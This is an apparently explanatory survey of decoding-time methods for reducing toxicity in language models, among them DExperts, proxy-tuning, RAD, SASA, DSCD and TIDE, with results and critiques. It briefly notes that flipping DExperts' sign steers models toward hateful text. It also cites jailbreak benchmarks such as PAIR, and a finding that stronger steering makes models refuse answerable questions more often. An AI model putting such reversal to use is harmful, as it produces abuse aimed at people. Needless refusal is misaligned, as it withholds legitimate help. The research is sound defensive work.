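
DExperts steers with the same strength whatever the earlier text looked like. Both small models read the whole text before predicting the next token, so context still affects the steering, but DExperts keeps no running total of evidence that the text is toxic. It can therefore steer before any toxic text appears, but it also changes word choices in passages that need no correction.

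Real experts and anti-experts only approximate these ideal probabilities, because they are trained on people's comments but steer text from the base model. The derivation still explains why the ratio is useful even for an early word. The labels apply to whole comments, so the ratio reflects how comments containing that word tend to end. FUDGE gets similar information about how a text is likely to end by training a classifier on unfinished text.

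### Training the expert and the anti-expert

Liu and colleagues took their training text from Jigsaw's Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification challenge, a public competition that used online comments labelled by human annotators. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its annotators had marked it toxic and as non-toxic if none had, and they left out the rest. This gave 159,782 toxic comments and 1,401,762 non-toxic ones.

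Each model learns only from its own set of comments, and the formula does not use the overall share of toxic comments. The unequal sizes of the two sets therefore do not bias the method towards treating text as harmless.

Both models started as ordinary copies of GPT-2 and were each trained on one pass through their comments. The researchers trained pairs in three sizes, with 124 million, 355 million or 774 million parameters per model. On a single graphics processor, the smallest anti-expert took 18 minutes to train and the largest took 1 hour and 37 minutes. The largest expert took about 14 and a half hours because it had nine times as much text.

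The expert's main purpose is to resemble the anti-expert in everything except toxicity, so that the subtraction cancels out the style and usual topics of online comments. GeDi's comparison of two labels has the same effect. Without the expert, DExperts would also steer away from words that are merely typical of comment sections. The expert is not meant to be free of prejudice, and Liu and colleagues consider such a model impossible to build.

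### Results on non-toxic prompts

Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on GPT-2 large with the same 10,000 non-toxic prompts that they used for GeDi.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.520 |
| Expert alone, without the base model | 0.485 | 0.464 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 |
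| DExperts, large pair | 0.314 | 0.128 |
| DExperts, medium pair | 0.307 | 0.125 |
| DExperts, small pair | 0.302 | 0.118 |

The large pair cut toxicity probability by three-quarters. Text generated directly from the non-toxic expert was nearly as toxic as GPT-2's, so the benefit comes from contrasting the two models rather than from the clean training text alone.

The smallest pair reduced toxicity as much as the largest, although the text it produced had somewhat higher perplexity. Each model in the smallest pair has less than a sixth of the base model's parameters, so a developer can train the pair with little compute and apply it to a model that would take a lot of compute to retrain.

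Liu and colleagues conclude that combining the models' predictions directly works better than turning them into a class probability, as GeDi does. The toxicity results do not isolate the effect of this choice, because GeDi's released guide was trained on data from a different Jigsaw competition and the two methods also filter candidate words differently. For sentiment, the researchers also trained a GeDi guide on the same film reviews as their own models, and it performed 1 to 2% worse than the released guide. The training data therefore do not explain DExperts' lead on sentiment, but whether they explain its lead on toxicity remains open.

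#### Steering with the anti-expert alone

A developer may have examples of unwanted text but no matching set of acceptable text. For this case, Liu and colleagues tested a version in which the base model also serves as the expert:

P(new) = softmax((1 + α)z − αz⁻)

Toxicity probability was 0.191, slightly better than GeDi but clearly worse than the full method. This may be because the base model and the anti-expert differ too little. In the earlier example, the base model gives "her" a probability of 0.5 and the anti-expert gives it 0.6, so with α = 2 "her" keeps a probability of 0.28, compared with 0.02 under the full method. Part of the difference between the two models also concerns style rather than toxicity, because the base model learned from general web pages and the anti-expert from comments.

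The sentiment experiment showed more plainly that steering away from one kind of text does not reliably produce its opposite. Liu and colleagues collected 2,500 prompts for which all 25 of GPT-2's continuations were negative, then tried to steer towards positive text. The full method produced positive continuations 36% of the time and GeDi 27%. Steering with only an anti-expert trained on negative reviews produced them 4% of the time.

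#### The human comparison

Because toxicity classifiers make mistakes, the researchers also asked people to compare texts. They took 120 of the non-toxic prompts and paired continuations from DExperts with continuations from GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT and GeDi, making 960 comparisons. Three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged each pair and could call it a tie.

Raters judged DExperts' output less toxic more often than that of every other method, but its margin over unsteered GPT-2 was only 10 percentage points. They found those two equally fluent.

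This margin looks small beside the fall in toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.128 because toxicity probability depends on the most toxic of 25 continuations, while raters saw only one from each model. Most single continuations of a non-toxic prompt are harmless even without steering, so most pairs had little toxicity to remove. The raters' comparison supports the direction of the automatic result but provides little evidence of its size.

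### How much data and access the method needs

Toxic comments can be hard to collect, especially for a community with its own definition of harm. Liu and colleagues therefore trained pairs of GPT-2 large models on five smaller datasets and tested each pair on 1,000 prompts. The smallest dataset had 40,960 tokens for each model, or about 650 comments, less than 0.4% of the full toxic set. Training on it took about three minutes, and the resulting pair lowered expected maximum toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. Larger datasets gave better results.

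Because the two small models learn quickly, they are easy to adapt and to misuse. Reversing the sign of α, or swapping the two models, steers the base model towards toxic text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the technique to generate hateful text automatically.

DExperts needs the base model's output but not its weights or internal states. The researchers demonstrated this by steering Ada, a version of GPT-3, through OpenAI's online interface. The interface returned the probabilities of only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, so DExperts reweighted those and ignored the rest. Toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111, much as it had for GPT-2. The expert and anti-expert were GPT-2 models, which shows that they do not have to be copies of the model they steer.

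The two small models must share the base model's vocabulary, because the program adds the logits token by token. The base model's interface must also return probabilities for enough tokens. If it returned only the most likely token, the program would have no alternatives to reweight.

### Two tests from 2026

Two recent papers reran DExperts on GPT-2 and got very different results. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) steered GPT-2 small with the small expert and anti-expert released by the original researchers. They set α = 1.5 and generated one continuation per prompt. The share of continuations with a toxicity score of at least 0.5 fell from 4.2% to 0.0%.

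The true rate is unlikely to be zero. In the 2021 test, 11.8% of prompts still produced at least one toxic text in 25 tries with the small pair. The average risk per continuation was therefore at least about 0.5%, and a modest sample could easily contain no toxic text at that rate. The new experiment also added a penalty for repeated words, which may have changed the text in other ways. The experiment does confirm that the released models work as described on ordinary prompts.

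Surana and colleagues then used prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements that express prejudice against minority groups without slurs or swearing. 1.5% of the steered continuations scored as toxic, and the researchers conclude that DExperts is brittle against implied hate. The evidence for this is thin, because they didn't run the unsteered model on these prompts for comparison and they allowed 30 new tokens instead of 20. Their explanation is still plausible. If an anti-expert is trained mostly on openly abusive comments, its training data includes few examples of polite prejudice, and the ratio P⁺ / P⁻ can only reflect differences between the two training sets.

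Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) report a much less favourable result in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*. They used GPT-2 large and 1,199 prompts from the "challenging" part of RealToxicityPrompts, generating three continuations per prompt at a temperature of 0.1.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, unsteered | 0.591 | 63.9% |
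| DExperts | 0.527 | 56.2% |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 25.0% |

This is the opposite of how GeDi and DExperts ranked in the 2021 test. The harder prompts may be part of the reason. GeDi steers very strongly after a hostile opening, as the comparison of odds and probabilities showed, while DExperts steers no more strongly than usual.

The low temperature may matter even more. At a temperature of 0.1, the base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the earlier example become 0.994, 0.006 and 0.0001. If the program applies the temperature before it cuts the list, only "her" remains, and the expert and anti-expert cannot change the choice. If it applies the temperature after adding their difference, it picks "his" almost every time. The steered text had a perplexity of 4.18, compared with 4.13 without steering, which suggests that DExperts hardly altered the output in this test.

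Saglam and Kalogerias report that another method for adjusting token probabilities failed at low temperature because probability was too concentrated on a few tokens. They repeated part of their experiment at a temperature of 1 with 25 continuations but left out DExperts, so it is still uncertain how well DExperts handles strongly provocative prompts under its original settings.

Saglam and Kalogerias also left DExperts out of their tests on newer models because they regard it as heavily engineered for GPT-2. That is true of the released experts, which share GPT-2's vocabulary, but the formula has worked on much larger models.

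### Proxy-tuning: the same arithmetic on larger models

Alisa Liu, the first author of the DExperts paper, also led the work that extended it. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, changed what the two small models stand for. Their expert is a small model that has had further training, for example to follow instructions. Their anti-expert is the same small model before that training. They call the method proxy-tuning and normally set α to 1:

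P(new) = softmax(z + z⁺ − z⁻)

The anti-expert is now the small model before further training, rather than a model of toxic text. The difference z⁺ − z⁻ represents everything that the further training changed, including tone, format and willingness to refuse. Adding this difference to the logits of a larger model that has not had the further training approximates the result of training that model directly.

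The formula can also be read as z⁺ + (z − z⁻), which starts from the small trained model and adds whatever the larger base model has gained from its size.

For instruction-following, the researchers used Meta's Llama 2 models. The expert was the 7-billion-parameter chat model, and the anti-expert was the 7-billion-parameter base model. Together they steered the base models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters.

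In the toxicity test, each model had to complete a list of hateful statements from ToxiGen about a particular group. The test used 200 prompts for each of 14 groups. The responses were evaluated with a classifier developed by ToxiGen's creators rather than with Perspective API.

| Version | Toxic responses, 13B | Toxic responses, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, unsteered | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| Base model with proxy-tuning | 0.1% | 0.0% |
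| Chat version, trained directly | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The small chat model scored 0.0% on its own, so the larger base models could not improve on it. The experiment does show that the small model's behaviour carries over to a model ten times its size. Steering also preserves some of the larger model's ability. The steered 70B model solved 32.0% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 23.0% for the small chat model and 9.6% for the unsteered 70B model. The directly trained 70B chat model solved 51.8%.

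These toxicity figures are not comparable with those from RealToxicityPrompts, because the prompts here are far more hostile and a steered model can pass by refusing. In one published example, the base model added another insult about disabled girls, while the steered model declined to continue and said that everyone deserves respect. That response suits a chat assistant, but a program meant to finish a user's sentence would need a harmless continuation.

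Proxy-tuning adds the difference across the whole vocabulary, without first limiting the choice to the base model's likely tokens. This probably helps the steered model refuse, since a refusal is an unlikely way to continue a list of insults. Liu, Han and colleagues found that the method can make very unlikely tokens the most probable. They used an expert trained on mathematics solutions with an unusual marker before the final answer. More than 99.7% of the steered models' answers contained the marker, although only the expert had been trained on that format.

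The researchers also varied α between 0.2 and 2 on a set of misleading questions. The share of truthful answers kept rising with α, but the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4, possibly because stronger steering made the model decline to answer more often. A high α can thus exaggerate caution along with the other effects of chat training.

Access to commercial models had become more restricted since the 2021 experiment with GPT-3. For GPT-3.5, OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a partly written response, so the team could steer only single-token answers. On multiple-choice questions about recent news, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. The same restrictions would have prevented the team from steering whole sentences away from toxicity.

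### Later variants

Several later projects keep the subtraction but remove one of its requirements. The 2025 paper *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* removes the need for the models to share a vocabulary of tokens by having each one predict the next byte, a unit of stored text that is often a single letter. In its experiment, a pair of 1-billion-parameter models from the OLMo 2 family steered a model from another family, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The combination performed better than either the Llama base model or the small trained expert alone. The experiment concerned general instruction training, so it shows that models from different families can be combined this way, but not that doing so reduces toxicity.

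*UniDetox* (2025) uses the contrast to create training data. It scores a text by log P(base) − log P(toxic), where the second probability comes from a model trained on toxic text. The anti-expert-only version of DExperts makes the same comparison. To a first approximation, training on high-scoring text moves a model's weights in the opposite direction from training on toxic text. The approach loses the main convenience of steering because each model needs further training, but it doesn't require extra models during generation.

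Another variant does not train experts. In *Beyond a Global Norm*, Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026) ran three copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They gave the first only the user's prompt, the second the prompt and material that encouraged acceptable language, and the third material that encouraged toxic language. They then combined the three copies' logits using the DExperts formula.

They aimed to match each user's own sensitivity to toxicity. They used PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses, and measured how far the toxicity scores of a new response were from those of the response the user had liked best. Steering reduced this distance by 28.9% on average. Seven methods in the comparison achieved reductions of between 28.4% and 47.4%, which put this one near the bottom, although its text had the lowest perplexity. The method also barely adapted to individual users,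 reducing toxicity in much the same way whichever kinds of abuse they disliked most.

The result also appears to be unstable. In a preliminary run with one random seed, every value of α from 0.25 to 1 made the match worse than no steering. The best value, 2.0, improved it by 8.6%. Diaconescu and colleagues chose 2.2 because it had the best average over several seeds, but it improved the match by only 2.1% in this run. The gap between that figure and the 28.9% improvement in the main test suggests that the benefit depends heavily on chance differences in the generated text.

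## Where else can the steering signal come from?

DExperts and GeDi depend on extra language models trained on labelled comments. Later methods take the steering signal from a reward model, the base model itself, a small model merged into the base model's output layer, or repeated queries to a toxicity scoring service.

### A reward model that reads unfinished text

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, steer with a small reward model that scores a text between 0 and 1, with higher scores for less toxic text. At each step, the program takes the k most probable tokens, adds each one in turn to the text so far and runs the reward model on the results. It then computes:

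P(new) = softmax(z + βρ)

Here z stands for the logits of the k tokens, ρ for their rewards and β for the control strength. Suppose two tokens are equally likely under the base model and have rewards of 0.95 and 0.90. The program then makes the higher-reward token 1.6 times as likely as the other at β = 10 and 148 times as likely at β = 100.

The reward model is GPT-2 small with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Deng and Raffel trained it on 2 million comments from the same Jigsaw competition that supplied DExperts' data. Like FUDGE's classifier, it learns from every beginning of each comment, but longer beginnings count for more:

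L = Σₜ t · (rₜ − r̂)² / (1 + 2 + … + l)

The comment has l tokens, rₜ is the model's prediction after t of them, and r̂ is the correct reward for the whole comment. If "You people are idiots" has four tokens, the prediction after "You" has a weight of 0.1 and the prediction after the full comment has 0.4. Training therefore penalizes the model less for misjudging an ambiguous opening than for misjudging a nearly complete insult.

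The reward model processes text only from left to right, so it can reuse earlier computations. With 20 candidates at each of 20 steps, it processes 400 tokens. Reprocessing the whole continuation for each candidate would bring that to 4,200 tokens, not counting the prompt.

Deng and Raffel tested reward-augmented decoding (RAD) on GPT-2 large with the 10,000 non-toxic prompts from the DExperts experiment. Perspective API had changed since 2021, so they rescored the older methods' outputs. The new scores are much lower than the originals.

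| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, unsteered | 0.384 | 0.257 |
| DAPT | 0.270 | 0.093 |
| GeDi | 0.242 | 0.055 |
| DExperts | 0.201 | 0.021 |
| RAD, β = 10 | 0.265 | 0.076 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 0.183 | 0.014 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.148 | 0.005 |

In these results, RAD sampled from only the 20 most probable tokens, while the unsteered model and DExperts used nucleus sampling. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024) reran RAD with nucleus sampling in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*. At β = 100, toxicity probability fell from 0.191 to 0.033. This is a cut of 83%, compared with 98% for RAD in the original test and 92% for DExperts in the table. RAD clearly works, but its lead over DExperts may partly reflect the narrower choice of tokens.

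The same reward model steered Meta's first LLaMA models, which have between 7 and 65 billion parameters and no safety training. The largest model's toxicity probability fell from 0.215 to 0.081 at β = 100. Deng and Raffel suggest the effect was weaker than on GPT-2 because LLaMA splits text into different tokens, which can distort the reward model's scores. They recommend using a reward model from the same family as the base model.

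### A critic trained on the base model's own text

RAD's reward model is trained on people's comments but used to score a language model's text. *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022) avoids this mismatch with a critic, which in reinforcement learning is a model that predicts the final reward of an unfinished attempt.

Training works like a game. The base model continues a prompt at a high temperature, which produces varied text. A separate classifier, trained on the Jigsaw comments, scores only the finished text. The critic then compares its prediction at each token with its prediction one token later:

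δₜ = rₜ + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

V(t) is the predicted reward after t tokens. The actual reward rₜ is zero until the text is complete, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. If the critic predicts 0.8 after one token and 0.5 after the next, δ is about −0.3 when γ is close to 1, and training lowers the earlier prediction. Over many texts, the final scores influence predictions for earlier and earlier tokens. The base model's weights do not change.

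During generation, the program multiplies each candidate's probability by the change in predicted reward:

P(new) = P(base) × V(text + x) / V(text)

This is Bayes' rule with the denominator kept in. The denominator matters when the program adjusts only some tokens, because it keeps their probabilities on the same scale as the rest. Kim and colleagues adjusted the ten most probable tokens.

The critic for GPT-2 large was trained on about 90,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and tested on the usual 10,000 non-toxic ones. Toxicity probability was 0.081 with the critic, compared with 0.520 for the unsteered model and 0.128 for DExperts. The last two figures came from the 2021 DExperts paper, so different versions of Perspective API may have scored the texts. The critic's texts were also generated with top-ten sampling, which may lower toxicity by itself. In a separate comparison of 200 samples,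 human raters more often judged the critic's text less toxic than that of GPT-2 or DExperts. This is better evidence for the method than the difference between 0.081 and 0.128.

The critic takes the base model's internal vectors as input, so a new base model needs a new critic. RAD's reward model can score text from any source.

### The base model as its own judge

#### Self-debiasing with a prompt

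A language model trained on plenty of abuse may be able to recognise it. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, tested this by showing models a sentence, asking whether it contained, for example, a threat, and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They used 20,000 sentences generated by GPT-2 for each of six attributes and took Perspective API's scores as the correct answers. Average accuracy was 72.7% for GPT-2 XL and 87.3% for the largest version of Google's T5, which has 11 billion parameters. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance. Borderline sentences would probably be harder, because the test used only those with the highest and lowest scores for each attribute.

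Self-debiasing uses this knowledge during generation. The program runs the base model twice for each token, once on the ordinary text and once with an added introduction that encourages the unwanted behaviour, such as "The following text contains a threat:". It then subtracts the two probabilities:

Δ(x) = P(x | text) − P(x | introduction + text)

A negative Δ means that the introduction made the token more likely, which suggests that the token belongs to the unwanted kind of text. The simplest version sets the probability of such tokens to zero, leaves the others unchanged, and then rescales. The example below applies it to the earlier sentence "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", with invented probabilities.

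| Token | Ordinary text | With the introduction | Δ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0 |
| his | 0.30 | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.60 |
| a | 0.20 | 0.15 | +0.05 | 0.40 |

Perplexity can't be computed when probabilities are exactly zero, so a gentler version lowers them gradually instead, with a control strength called λ (lambda). The prompted base model replaces DExperts' anti-expert and needs no training or labelled data. A developer can also change the target by rewriting one sentence. But the base model has to understand that sentence, and the self-diagnosis results suggest that small models often do not.

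Ko and colleagues tested self-debiasing on GPT-2 large with RealToxicityPrompts' "challenging" prompts, which had provoked toxic text from a range of older models. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.883 to 0.380 at λ = 10 and 0.263 at λ = 100. In the same test, RAD at its strongest setting lowered it only to 0.383, though its text was more fluent.

#### SASA: a boundary in the model's representations

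Ko and colleagues' method, self-disciplined autoregressive sampling (SASA), is designed to detect toxicity from the vectors that the base model computes as it processes text. They ran about 2 million Jigsaw comments through the base model and kept the vector for the last token of each. The vectors for toxic and non-toxic comments form two overlapping clusters, and SASA draws a flat boundary between them.

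If μ₁ is the average vector of the non-toxic comments, μ₂ that of the toxic ones and C the covariance matrix, which describes how the vectors spread around these averages, the boundary follows directly:

w = C⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂) / 2

b = (μ₁ + μ₂) / 2

The vector w points from the toxic side towards the non-toxic side, and b is the midpoint. For each candidate token x, the program computes the new text's distance from the boundary, called the margin:

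m(x) = w · (g(text + x) − b) / ‖w‖

Here g is the vector that the base model computes for the text. A positive margin means that the text lies on the non-toxic side. The program turns the margins of the candidates into positive numbers that add up to 1, then adds them to the logits:

P(new) = softmax(z + β · softmax(m))

With three candidates whose margins are 2, 1 and 0, the inner softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At β = 10, the first token's probability rises about 67-fold relative to the second's. Ko and colleagues used values of β up to 500, at which the token with the largest margin is often chosen almost regardless of the base model's probabilities. In one published example, steering lowered the probability of "and" from 0.58 to 0 and raised that of "even" from 0.04 to 0.99.

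The researchers prove that this formula gives the best possible trade-off between a high score and a small Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model's predictions, the same measure of change that PPLM penalises. The proof also applies to RAD, which uses the same formula with a different score. But it covers only one token at a time and does not show whether a high score means harmless text.

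The boundary also depends on how SASA labels the comments. It counts a comment as non-toxic only if its toxicity label is exactly zero and puts all others in the toxic group. That group therefore includes many comments that most readers would accept, whereas DExperts' toxic set contained only comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic.

The next table shows Ko and colleagues' results for the base version of Llama 2 7B, with 25 continuations per prompt and β = 500 for both steering methods.

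| Method | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, challenging prompts | Toxicity probability, challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.323 | 0.190 | 0.870 | 0.974 |
| RAD | 0.143 | 0.027 | 0.481 | 0.499 |
| SASA | 0.101 | 0.021 | 0.426 | 0.447 |

SASA had the lower scores, but the same β does not mean equally strong steering, because the two methods' scores have different scales. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that SASA does not always balance toxicity and fluency better.

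Most of the toxicity that remained with SASA after challenging prompts was swearing. SASA cut Perspective's rate for threats from 0.308 to 0.024 and for identity attacks from 0.249 to 0.017, but for profanity only from 0.929 to 0.380. A word filter does little against toxicity by itself, but adding one that blocked 403 words to SASA lowered toxicity probability from 0.447 to 0.080. It also made the text considerably less fluent.

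#### DSCD: contrasting the model's layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers and normally predicts the next token only from the last one. A program can also apply the model's output step to an earlier layer and obtain that layer's prediction. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, use differences between these predictions to steer the model, in four steps:

1. The program compares the model's internal states for a safe response and an unsafe one. It labels the layer where they differ most the "toxic layer".
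2. For each new token, it finds the layer whose prediction differs most from the toxic layer's and labels it the "safety layer". The layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's becomes the "hallucination layer".
3. It combines the three predictions into an estimate of what the model should avoid: q(avoid) = q(hallucination) − q(safety) + q(toxic).
4. It divides the final layer's probabilities by this estimate and rescales them. It considers only tokens that were already fairly likely under the final layer.

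A faster version finds the toxic layer in advance and uses the same one for every prompt.

The last step is close to DExperts with only an anti-expert, except that the anti-expert comes from inside the base model. It is less well justified, because the "safety layer" is just the layer whose predictions differ most from the toxic layer's, and no step checks that those predictions are safe. The estimate can also fall below zero. If a token's probabilities at the three layers are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, the estimate is 0.1 − 0.5 + 0.2 = −0.2, and the logarithm in the published formula is undefined. An implementation has to handle such tokens separately.

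Dong and colleagues measured how often a model responded safely to SafeEdit, a set of harmful requests and attempts to get around a model's refusals. For a version of Llama 2 7B trained for chat without the usual restrictions, the average rate of safe responses rose from 36.0% to 50.9%. These rates measure refusal of harmful requests, so they are not comparable with Perspective scores for continued sentences.

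### A calibration model merged at the output layer

Tian, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Detoxification of Large Language Models through Output-layer Fusion with a Calibration Model*, trained a small model with three layers on non-toxic text and mixed its final vector into the base model's:

h(new) = α · A · h(calibration) + (1 − α) · h(base)

The program uses this mixture to predict the next token. Because the two models represent words differently, the researchers first trained the matrix A to translate between them. For each word in both vocabularies, the training brings the calibration model's translated vector close to the base model's vector for the same word and away from the base model's vectors for ten random words. The researchers set α to 0.1, so nine-tenths of the mixture came from the base model.

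Four versions of Llama 2 7B were tested on 1,199 challenging prompts. One was an uncensored chat model, and the other three were specialised, including one for medicine and one for finance.

| Model | Toxicity, unsteered | Toxicity, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Uncensored chat | 41.59 | 41.07 |
| LLaMA-2-7b-GTL-Delta | 39.15 | 38.56 |
| Medical | 46.18 | 46.17 |
| Finance | 41.87 | 38.59 |

Three of the four changes are smaller than 0.6 points out of 100 and could easily be due to chance. Tian and colleagues argue that the text improved more than the scores reflect and give two examples. But in both, the steered model continued with the same phrase about an "upcoming re-election", which makes no sense after the second prompt.

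The weak effect may arise because the calibration model learns only from acceptable text, with no toxic counterpart to subtract. Liu and colleagues had found that a non-toxic expert without an anti-expert was nearly as toxic as GPT-2.

### TIDE: repeated queries to a closed scorer

The methods so far require training or rely on the base model's knowledge of toxicity. Saglam and Kalogerias, whose comparison of DExperts and GeDi appeared in the previous section, developed test-time iterative detoxification via embeddings (TIDE), which instead queries Perspective API during generation.

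TIDE changes the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens when they enter the model. Let X be these vectors and Φ(X) the toxicity score of the continuation that the model writes from them. Perspective API returns a score but no gradient, so the program has to estimate which direction lowers the score by trial and error:

1. It generates a continuation from X and obtains its score, Φ(X).
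2. It makes N copies of X and adds different random noise to each. Copy i becomes X + μUᵢ, where Uᵢ is the noise and μ sets its size.
3. It generates a continuation from each copy and has Perspective API score them all.
4. It averages the noise, weighting each Uᵢ by how much it raised or lowered the score:

g = (1/N) Σᵢ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] · Uᵢ

5. It moves X a fixed distance η in the opposite direction: X ← X − η · g / ‖g‖.
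6. If the new vectors point in too different a direction from the original prompt's, it moves them back to a set limit.
7. It scores a continuation from the new X and stops if the score is below 0.5. Otherwise it starts another round, up to a maximum of ten.

Suppose the original continuation scores 0.80, two noisy copies score 0.60 and 0.90, and μ is 0.1. The weights are (0.60 − 0.80) / 0.1 = −2 and (0.90 − 0.80) / 0.1 = 1, so g = (−2U₁ + U₂) / 2. The program moves against g, towards U₁, the noise that lowered the score, and away from U₂, the noise that raised it.

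With enough copies, g approaches the gradient of the average score around X. The supporting theory assumes that small changes to X cause only small changes in the score. This assumption is doubtful when the model nearly always picks the most probable token, because a tiny change to X can then replace one word with another and make the score jump. Averaging over noisy copies smooths out some of these jumps.

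The changes are too small to alter the prompt's wording. When Saglam and Kalogerias converted the adjusted vectors back to tokens, they recovered the original prompt every time. The base model therefore receives the same words in slightly different numerical form. The method requires access to the model's embeddings, which a text-only interface does not provide.

#### Comparison on four base models

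The main test used the same challenging prompts and the same temperature, 0.1, as the comparison of DExperts and GeDi. None of the four models had safety training. Each cell shows expected maximum toxicity, then toxicity probability.

| Base model | Unsteered | SASA, β = 100 | RAD, β = 100 | TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.572 / 0.617 | 0.576 / 0.629 | 0.167 / 0.069 | 0.184 / 0.060 |
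| Qwen3-4B | 0.341 / 0.295 | 0.331 / 0.289 | 0.129 / 0.054 | 0.144 / 0.003 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.547 / 0.588 | 0.522 / 0.561 | 0.149 / 0.069 | 0.151 / 0.002 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.591 / 0.639 | 0.579 / 0.621 | 0.134 / 0.046 | 0.156 / 0.003 |

RAD had slightly lower expected maximum toxicity than TIDE on every model, though its text was less fluent at this setting. TIDE had a lower toxicity probability, largely because of its stopping rule. The metric counts texts that score 0.5 or higher on Perspective API, and TIDE continues until the same API scores the text below 0.5.

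To check this, the researchers scored the texts with Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, and compared TIDE with the RAD setting closest to it in fluency. Expected maximum toxicity was 0.123 for TIDE and 0.127 for RAD on Llama, and 0.114 and 0.121 on GPT-2. The gap was larger on Gemma (0.112 and 0.145) and Qwen (0.091 and 0.237). TIDE therefore still has an advantage when a different classifier scores the texts, but it is very small on Llama and GPT-2.

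SASA had little effect in this test. Saglam and Kalogerias attribute this to the low temperature, but RAD uses the same formula and did well, so the temperature cannot be the whole reason. RAD may have done better because it always considers a fixed number of candidates, while nucleus sampling at a temperature of 0.1 may leave only one. Much stronger steering lowered SASA's toxicity probability to 0.252 on Gemma (at β = 500) but hardly helped on GPT-2.

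At a temperature of 1 with 25 continuations, SASA recovered on GPT-2.

| Method, temperature 1 | Toxicity probability, GPT-2 large | Toxicity probability, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.991 | 0.637 |
| SASA, β = 100 | 0.443 | 0.595 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.226 | 0.492 |
| TIDE | 0.000 | 0.000 |

In this setting, TIDE averaged the scores of eight continuations for each version of the prompt, so a round with the original prompt and eight noisy copies needed 72 scored texts. Even at the lower temperature, TIDE with Llama needed 17 texts per round and 3.15 rounds on average, for a total of about 54 texts.

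The obvious alternative is to generate as many ordinary continuations as TIDE does and keep the least toxic, but Saglam and Kalogerias do not report this comparison. At a temperature of 0.1, this method would probably fail because the continuations would be nearly identical. At a temperature of 1, it might do well, so the perfect scores in the table do not show that TIDE's search for a direction works better than repeated sampling.

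### Does steering help a safety-trained model?

Most of these results come from base models without safety training. Companies usually train chat models to avoid abuse and refuse harmful requests, which leaves less for steering to correct.

Ko and colleagues applied SASA to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has had safety training. Without steering, the model's toxicity probability over 25 continuations of challenging prompts was still 0.892. SASA reduced this to 0.208 at β = 100 and 0.171 at β = 500.

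The reduction was larger than for the base version of Llama 2 7B, which still had a toxicity probability of 0.447 with SASA. The researchers suggest that safety training makes toxicity easier to detect in a model's internal vectors. But the two models also belong to different generations, so separating the effect of safety training from other improvements would require testing the base version of Llama 3.1. The prompts were fragments of hostile web text, which people rarely ask a chat model to finish. Another reason for caution is that SASA failed on base models at low temperatures, which many applications use.

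Dong and colleagues tested DSCD on two safety-trained models with SafeEdit. The table gives the percentage of safe responses.

| Model | Type of request | Unsteered | DSCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Average of five test conditions | 57.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Harmful question alone | 90.5 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | Average of five test conditions | 42.1 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | Harmful question alone | 76.3 | 69.6 |

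Steering made the models safer against prompts designed to defeat their safety training, but slightly less safe when someone asked a harmful question directly. The Llama percentages are consistent with samples of 210 prompts per condition without steering and 135 with it, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

DSCD also improved models that had received further training. Supervised training on safe responses raised Qwen2's average from 42.1% to 56.4%, and adding DSCD raised it to 72.8%. In Kim and colleagues' sentiment experiments, reinforcement learning made 94% of GPT-2 medium's film reviews positive, and adding their critic raised this to 99%. Steering and training can complement each other, at least while the trained model still makes mistakes.

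Steering adds nothing when a chat model already has almost no failures. Llama 2 7B Chat had none on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and DSCD left that result unchanged. Against PAIR, an automated attack that keeps rewriting a request until the model complies, DSCD cut the success rate from 18% to 10%. Another method, SafeDecoding, cut it to 4%, but the model's score on ordinary instructions fell from 93.9 to 77.6, compared with 91.8 under DSCD.

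Results also depend on how researchers judge the responses. In the same comparison, unsteered Llama 2 7B Chat had no failures on SafeEdit either, although only 57.5% of its responses counted as safe in the main experiment. The two tests presumably used different criteria for an unsafe response.

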